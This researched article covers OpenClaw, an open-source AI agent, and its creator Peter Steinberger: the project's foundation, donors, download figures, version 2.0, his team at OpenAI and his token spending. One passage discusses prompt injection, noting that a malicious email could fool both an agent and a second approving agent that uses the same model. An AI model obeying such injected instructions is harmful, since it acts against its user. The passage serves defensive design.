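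The claim that such hours are illegal is only partly true. European Union rules limit the working week to 48 hours on average and generally require a day off each week, so six eight-hour days are within the limit, but working seven days every week is not. Some countries let employees agree to longer hours. One is the United Kingdom, where Steinberger was living at the time and which kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Senior managers are often exempt, and founders who employ themselves can usually work as much as they like.

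Steinberger's own career is also evidence against his argument about European rules. He built PSPDFKit in Austria, working most weekends, and made enough from it to retire. The rules may have made this harder, but they didn't prevent it.

The developer Eran Boudjna, whom OMR quotes, objected to the attack on workers' rights. He accused Steinberger of first giving "malware" to unsuspecting AI fans and then praising America for letting people work themselves to death. The malware charge is unfair, since OpenClaw wasn't malicious, even if some of the skills were. But Boudjna has a good point about the hours. Steinberger could choose to work seven days a week because he was rich and enjoyed it. An employee whose boss expects the same may not have much choice, and the rules are mainly there to protect that employee.

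Andreas Schwarzenbrunner, a partner at the Austrian investment firm Speedinvest, blamed Europe for different reasons. He thought OpenClaw could have been the start of an important AI centre there, and that Austria and the European Commission should have offered Steinberger money, computing power and access to talented people from around the world.

More money probably wouldn't have changed Steinberger's decision, because he already had plenty of willing investors and didn't want them. Access to computing power and new models better explains his choice, since he said he was looking for both. A European government could have paid for the computing power, but it couldn't have shown him OpenAI's unreleased research.

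Regulation also seems unlikely to have been his main reason for leaving, although the headline of Briefly's digest suggests it was. He doesn't mention it in the blog post, and his complaint was about what would happen if he built a company in Europe, when he had just said he didn't want to build one anywhere. Roytburg writes that European regulations had "bogged down" Steinberger, but gives no example of a rule that had held up OpenClaw.

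When Heath met him a few weeks after he joined OpenAI, Steinberger still officially lived in the UK. He hoped to move to San Francisco soon but was once again waiting for an American visa.

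## After the move: the foundation and his work at OpenAI

Steinberger announced in February that OpenClaw would move to a foundation, but he still had to create it, which took about five months. He worked on it with Dave Morin, an American entrepreneur who founded the investment firm Offline Ventures. Morin discussed the plan on 3 March in an episode of the podcast This Week in Startups, *How the OpenClaw foundation bullet-proofed its future* (2026). That title was premature, since the foundation was still only "almost operational" and waiting for a bank account according to *OpenClaw Foundation*, a set of notes on a talk from 17 April. Steinberger found American banking "slow and very confused when you're not American".

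Volunteers ran the project in the meantime. In *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success*, Osawa and Drew describe them trying to keep up with demand while OpenClaw decided whether to remain an experiment or become something companies could rely on. After two releases went badly in late April, the project published a post called "OpenClaw Had a Rough Week".

Morin and Steinberger announced the finished foundation in an undated post on OpenClaw's website. They probably published it in July, since they mention five months of user gatherings, which began in February, and give 11 August as the date of the next one.

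### Who controls the foundation

The foundation is a 501(c)(3), the American legal form for charities. It has no shareholders, so nobody can buy control of it as Insight bought control of PSPDFKit, and it can't pay profits to its founders. Steinberger wrote on X that it has "sponsors rather than owners".

The foundation's legal form doesn't determine who makes the decisions. Morin was the first outside member of the board, which suggests at least one insider, presumably Steinberger. Their announcement doesn't list the board. American charities normally have to publish a yearly return that names their directors, so the foundation's first return, probably in 2027, should name the full board.

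They don't mention who owns the OpenClaw name either. According to the April notes, one of the foundation's purposes is to keep the project's intellectual property outside OpenAI, so Steinberger presumably meant the foundation to hold the name. Who owns the code matters less, because the MIT licence lets anyone copy it. But a copy would probably need a different name, and most users would keep downloading the one called OpenClaw.

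In October the foundation won the right to run .claw, a web address ending like .com, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Foundation wins ICANN application for .claw top-level domain* (2026), an automated summary of a post by Steinberger. This would let the foundation decide who gets an address such as "project.claw", which could help against fake websites like those of January, though running .claw isn't the same as owning a trademark.

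Steinberger keeps a great deal of control. OpenClaw's author page lists him as "Clawfather, OpenClaw Foundation", and according to the announcement, "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." The foundation reportedly also has a technical steering committee, but it is unclear how much influence it can have if he has the last word.

Morin and Steinberger compare the foundation to the bodies behind Linux, Apache and Mozilla. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, also has the final say on its code, but he is paid by the Linux Foundation, which many companies fund. OpenAI pays Steinberger, and it has a direct interest in decisions such as which company's model OpenClaw offers new users first.

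The foundation better protects OpenClaw against OpenAI losing interest. If Steinberger left or OpenAI gave him other work, OpenClaw would still have a legal home and paid developers. Vincent Koc, an early maintainer, is now its chief architect and could take over the technical decisions.

### Who pays for it

The announcement names four major donors: the University of Michigan, OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. Michigan is the largest donor and has started an Institute for Agentic Computing to serve as OpenClaw's academic home. Offline Holdings is presumably connected to Morin's firm. If so, a board member's business is helping to fund the foundation. Morin and Steinberger don't give any amounts.

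The money pays for the project's first full-time team, which began with six engineers and four people working on partnerships, finance, community and recruitment. If each person costs $200,000 a year, the foundation needs $2 million a year for staff alone, more than eight times the highest estimate of what OpenClaw was costing Steinberger in February.

Other companies lend developers. Tencent has added full-time maintainers, and the software company Red Hat has a team that includes one of OpenClaw's core maintainers. Microsoft contributes code because its office agent, Scout, is built on OpenClaw. Nvidia offers NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's own open models and a more secure environment for running it.

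These companies make it harder for OpenAI to steer the project quietly. If OpenClaw began to work badly with other companies' models, Nvidia and Tencent would notice quickly, and both could afford to maintain their own version. But they mostly want an agent that suits businesses, and people who just want help with their email have no engineers on the project working on their behalf.

### "Little Switzerland"

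Heath (2026) reports in *OpenClaw's creator on joining OpenAI and what's next* that Steinberger, while having lunch with OpenAI's Codex team, insisted OpenClaw would be "little Switzerland", meaning neutral among the AI companies. In the summer announcement, he and Morin called it the "Switzerland of AI", where every lab could connect its models and help write common standards for agents.

This is largely true of the software. During installation, version 2.0 looks for a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, keys to paid AI services, and models on the user's own computer, so people can use OpenClaw without OpenAI.

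A local model costs only the computer and the electricity. Someone with an API key pays for every token, while a subscriber pays a fixed monthly price but can only use the programs the provider allows. Anthropic had blocked Steinberger's Austrian friend for connecting a Claude subscription to OpenClaw. Version 2.0 can find such a subscription, but whether it covers OpenClaw still depends on Anthropic's current rules. Heavy use can cost several times as much by the token as by subscription, so a provider that restricts its subscriptions can push people towards another company's model even if OpenClaw treats every model equally.

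Morin and Steinberger write that the foundation works with more than 30 organisations "across every major AI lab, cloud, and platform". They describe what OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Tencent contribute but don't mention Anthropic or Google, perhaps because those two gave no money or staff. Even so, a company with its own OpenClaw team, led by the person who makes the technical decisions, will get problems fixed more easily than one that has to file a bug report.

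### 100,000 issues and pull requests

By 4 July, 222 days after the first commit, OpenClaw had received 100,000 issues (bug reports or feature requests) and pull requests, or about 450 a day. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in one sequence, and OpenClaw had reached at least number 149,108 by 17 September, so the pace must have risen to more than 650 a day over the summer.

Pull request 149,108 came from an OpenClaw agent that Ben Welsh runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Kip's *The Clawtributor* (2026), a post on the agent's blog, explains that the names of stored passwords could run into the next column on the screen. The agent shortened the names, made the full name appear when the user points at the shortened one, and added tests. The maintainers accepted the change, and the agent had four more waiting.

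This correction was useful, but thousands of agents can produce similar ones all day. Many issues are also duplicates, and Steinberger uses his own agents partly to find them. The total shows how much material the maintainers have to deal with, but it is a poor measure of how much OpenClaw has improved or how many people care about it.

Public interest in OpenClaw had dropped substantially since its peak in March, according to Google search figures in Franzen's *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (2026). Techzine's *Will OpenClaw regain relevance with the 2.0 release?* suggests this was partly because many other products could now do what had made OpenClaw special.

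### What the downloads count

Morin and Steinberger write that "4.5 million new claws" are born every week. A later ClawBeat headline, *Peter Steinberger Almost Deleted OpenClaw. Then 4.7 Million People Downloaded It* (2026), counts a record 4.7 million downloads in one week as 4.7 million people. The 4.5 million figure is probably a download count too.

A download service counts every time a computer fetches the program, whether a person or an automated system requested it. OpenClaw had 106 releases in its first 230 days, or more than three a week, so someone who kept two computers up to date would account for more than six downloads a week. A company that tests its software 100 times a day, each time with a fresh copy of OpenClaw, would add 700 downloads a week without adding any users.

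Download counts can also miss users, because one copy on a server may serve a whole office, and someone who keeps using an old version isn't counted again. But repeated downloads are probably the larger error here. If OpenClaw had gained 4.5 million users every week, it would have had 45 million more after ten weeks, which doesn't fit with the falling interest.

Sign-ups for ClawCon, the series of user gatherings, give a much lower figure. Nearly 30,000 people signed up for 34 events in 16 countries over five months. This count is far below the number of users, since most users of a program never go to a meeting about it, but each sign-up was probably a person.

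### Version 2.0

OpenClaw normally had a new release every couple of days, but before version 2.0 there was none for nearly seven weeks. The developers had only meant to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app. They found that this affected nearly everything else, so the announcement on OpenClaw's website is titled *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*.

The release contained more than 16,000 pull requests from 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project. This was about half of all the pull requests OpenClaw had ever accepted, which puts the total at around 32,000. By late January, Steinberger had accepted about 500.

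People can't have examined all of this closely. At five minutes each, reviewing 16,000 pull requests would take more than 1,300 hours, or about 190 hours a week. Each of the foundation's six engineers would have had to spend 32 hours a week reading other people's changes. Agents must have done much of the checking, as they already did for Steinberger in January, but the program now has a staff, donors and large companies depending on it.

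The biggest change for users is in setup. They answer fewer questions during installation and finish setting up OpenClaw by talking to it. The announcement gives everyday examples of what they might do next. The agent can watch an inbox for emails from a child's school and send a Telegram message when there is homework. If the user's brother writes to ask which iPad the user bought for their dad, it can find the receipt and answer him.

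Version 2.0 also lets several people work with the same agent. The developers had wanted to hand tasks to one another, but whoever took over had to explain everything to the agent again. In a shared session, the second person can see the conversation and continue it. Franzen also lists role-based permissions, a way to require approval for certain actions, and auditing.

If Steinberger had started a company, he would have been tempted to keep a feature like auditing for paying customers. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes the whole program as open source, so the foundation has avoided the conflict he feared in this case.

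Steinberger's friend in Austria would probably find this version easier to install. It still isn't quite the agent that Steinberger promised to build for his mum, because some important protections are off by default, as The Register complained.

### His job at OpenAI

Steinberger is a member of OpenAI's technical staff, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenClaw小龙虾之父谈AI智能体* (2026). OpenAI gives this title to many engineers and researchers, so readers can infer little from it about his work. Heath reports that Steinberger was building a team in March. According to the foundation's announcement, he leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs, which works on "shared product improvements".

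The phrase could cover improvements to OpenClaw, to OpenAI's products or to both. OpenAI also provided Codex Security, a tool for finding vulnerabilities, but the announcement credits the company with it, not Steinberger. Altman had said Steinberger would drive the next generation of personal agents. None of these descriptions ties Steinberger to a particular OpenAI product for non-programmers, so crediting him with one would be a guess.

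There is much better evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to let him work on OpenClaw. In May, he and two others on the project were running about 100 copies of Codex, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. These ran by themselves in the cloud, whereas in January he had worked with five to ten agents in separate windows and started each task himself.

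Some agents reviewed every pull request, checked each commit for security problems or wrote fixes. Others measured the program's speed and reported slowdowns on Discord. When a fix went into the main version, an agent called ClawSweeper might find and close a six-month-old issue about the same problem. Some agents followed meetings and wrote code for features that people mentioned.

Steinberger has said that he is now limited by attention rather than tokens. For example, if 100 agents each needed a decision once an hour and three people shared the work, each person would have to make about 33 decisions an hour, with less than two minutes for each. More tokens would only lengthen the queue of decisions. The team can let agents decide more on their own, but then it knows less about what is going into OpenClaw.

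In October, he discussed this problem with Dane Knecht, Cloudflare's chief technology officer, at a Cloudflare conference in San Francisco. Knecht mentioned open-source maintainers who had received so much poor AI-written code that they no longer accepted pull requests from outsiders. Steinberger wanted contributors to show how they had got from the problem to the solution, because he trusts a result more when he can follow the reasoning. This request is milder than his earlier one for prompts instead of code.

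Knecht also asked whether people would soon each run hundreds of agents. Steinberger doubted it. He expects everyone to have an assistant that runs all day and works out what they need before they ask, which is close to the idea he had in the spring of 2025.

Steinberger said that users shouldn't give an agent every permission, even if better engineering reduces the risk of prompt injection. He suggested having a second agent approve the first one's actions, or discuss safer ways to do the same thing. This could stop many mistakes, but a malicious email may fool both agents if they use the same model and both read it. The second agent should therefore see as little of the original text as possible.

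### Ten million dollars in a month

At the same event, on 21 October, Steinberger estimated that he had used $10 million worth of tokens in the previous month. The audience gasped, and he added that "not all of that is useful", as quoted in ClawBeat's *OpenClaw creator spent $10 million on AI tokens last month* (2026). 金融界 writes that investors paid for the tokens, and the summary under Cawley's headline is "Shareholders pay for tokens".

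The figure is almost certainly based on list prices, because his earlier one was. In May he had posted a screenshot showing $1,305,088.81 for 30 days, covering 603 billion tokens and 7.6 million requests by the three-person team. He then explained that this was the price in Fast Mode, which gives quicker answers for more money, and that without it the same work would have cost about $300,000. Tom's Hardware adds that a $200 Codex subscription gave users $5,000 to $6,000 worth of tokens a month. Three very different prices for the same month's work follow from this:

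| Way of pricing the work | Cost for 30 days |
|---|---|
| List price with Fast Mode | $1.3 million |
| List price without Fast Mode | About $300,000 |
| Enough $200 subscriptions to cover it | $10,000 to $12,000 |

OpenAI's actual cost, which none of these figures measures, was for chips, buildings and electricity, and was probably less than the list price. But if the same chips could have served paying customers, OpenAI also gave up that revenue.

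How people count tokens can make an even bigger difference. 华尔街见闻's *月烧 1.5 万亿 token，年烧 1.32 亿美元* (2026) discusses Lauren Tan, an engineer at SpaceX's AI division whose public profile showed 1.5 trillion tokens in 30 days. One observer estimated the cost at about $11 million, using a price of $8 per million tokens. Another person's actual bill for a recent Claude model averaged 41 cents per million, and at that rate Tan's month would cost about $615,000.

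Most of the gap comes from caching, which lets providers charge less for repeated text. For that Claude model, new text costs $4 per million tokens and repeated text costs 20 cents. Steinberger's team averaged about 79,000 tokens per request in May, and much of that was probably repeated.

His May bill comes to $2.16 per million tokens in Fast Mode. At that rate, $10 million would buy about 4.6 trillion tokens, nearly eight times as many as he used in May. Without Fast Mode, it would buy about 20 trillion, or 33 times as many. The lower estimate is easier to believe, but the October figure was a remark on stage, and prices and models had changed since May. The October figure may also cover a team, as the May figure did.

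It is harder to tell whether the money was well spent. If OpenClaw accepted pull requests in September at the same rate as before version 2.0, it accepted almost 10,000 that month. If all the tokens went into those pull requests, each would have cost about $1,000 at list price, which is expensive for fixing an overlapping column but cheap for fixing a serious security hole. Steinberger calls the spending research into how people would build software if tokens cost nothing, so some waste is part of the experiment. The results will be most useful to others if token prices fall far enough for them to copy his approach.

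The experiment also affects the foundation's independence. Even at May's lower list price of $300,000 a month, the tokens were worth $3.6 million a year, probably more than the combined salaries of the foundation's first ten employees. Michigan may be the largest donor of money, but OpenAI's free computing could well be worth more. Without it, the foundation would keep its staff and could use cheaper models, but it would need another way to handle 650 new issues and pull requests a day.
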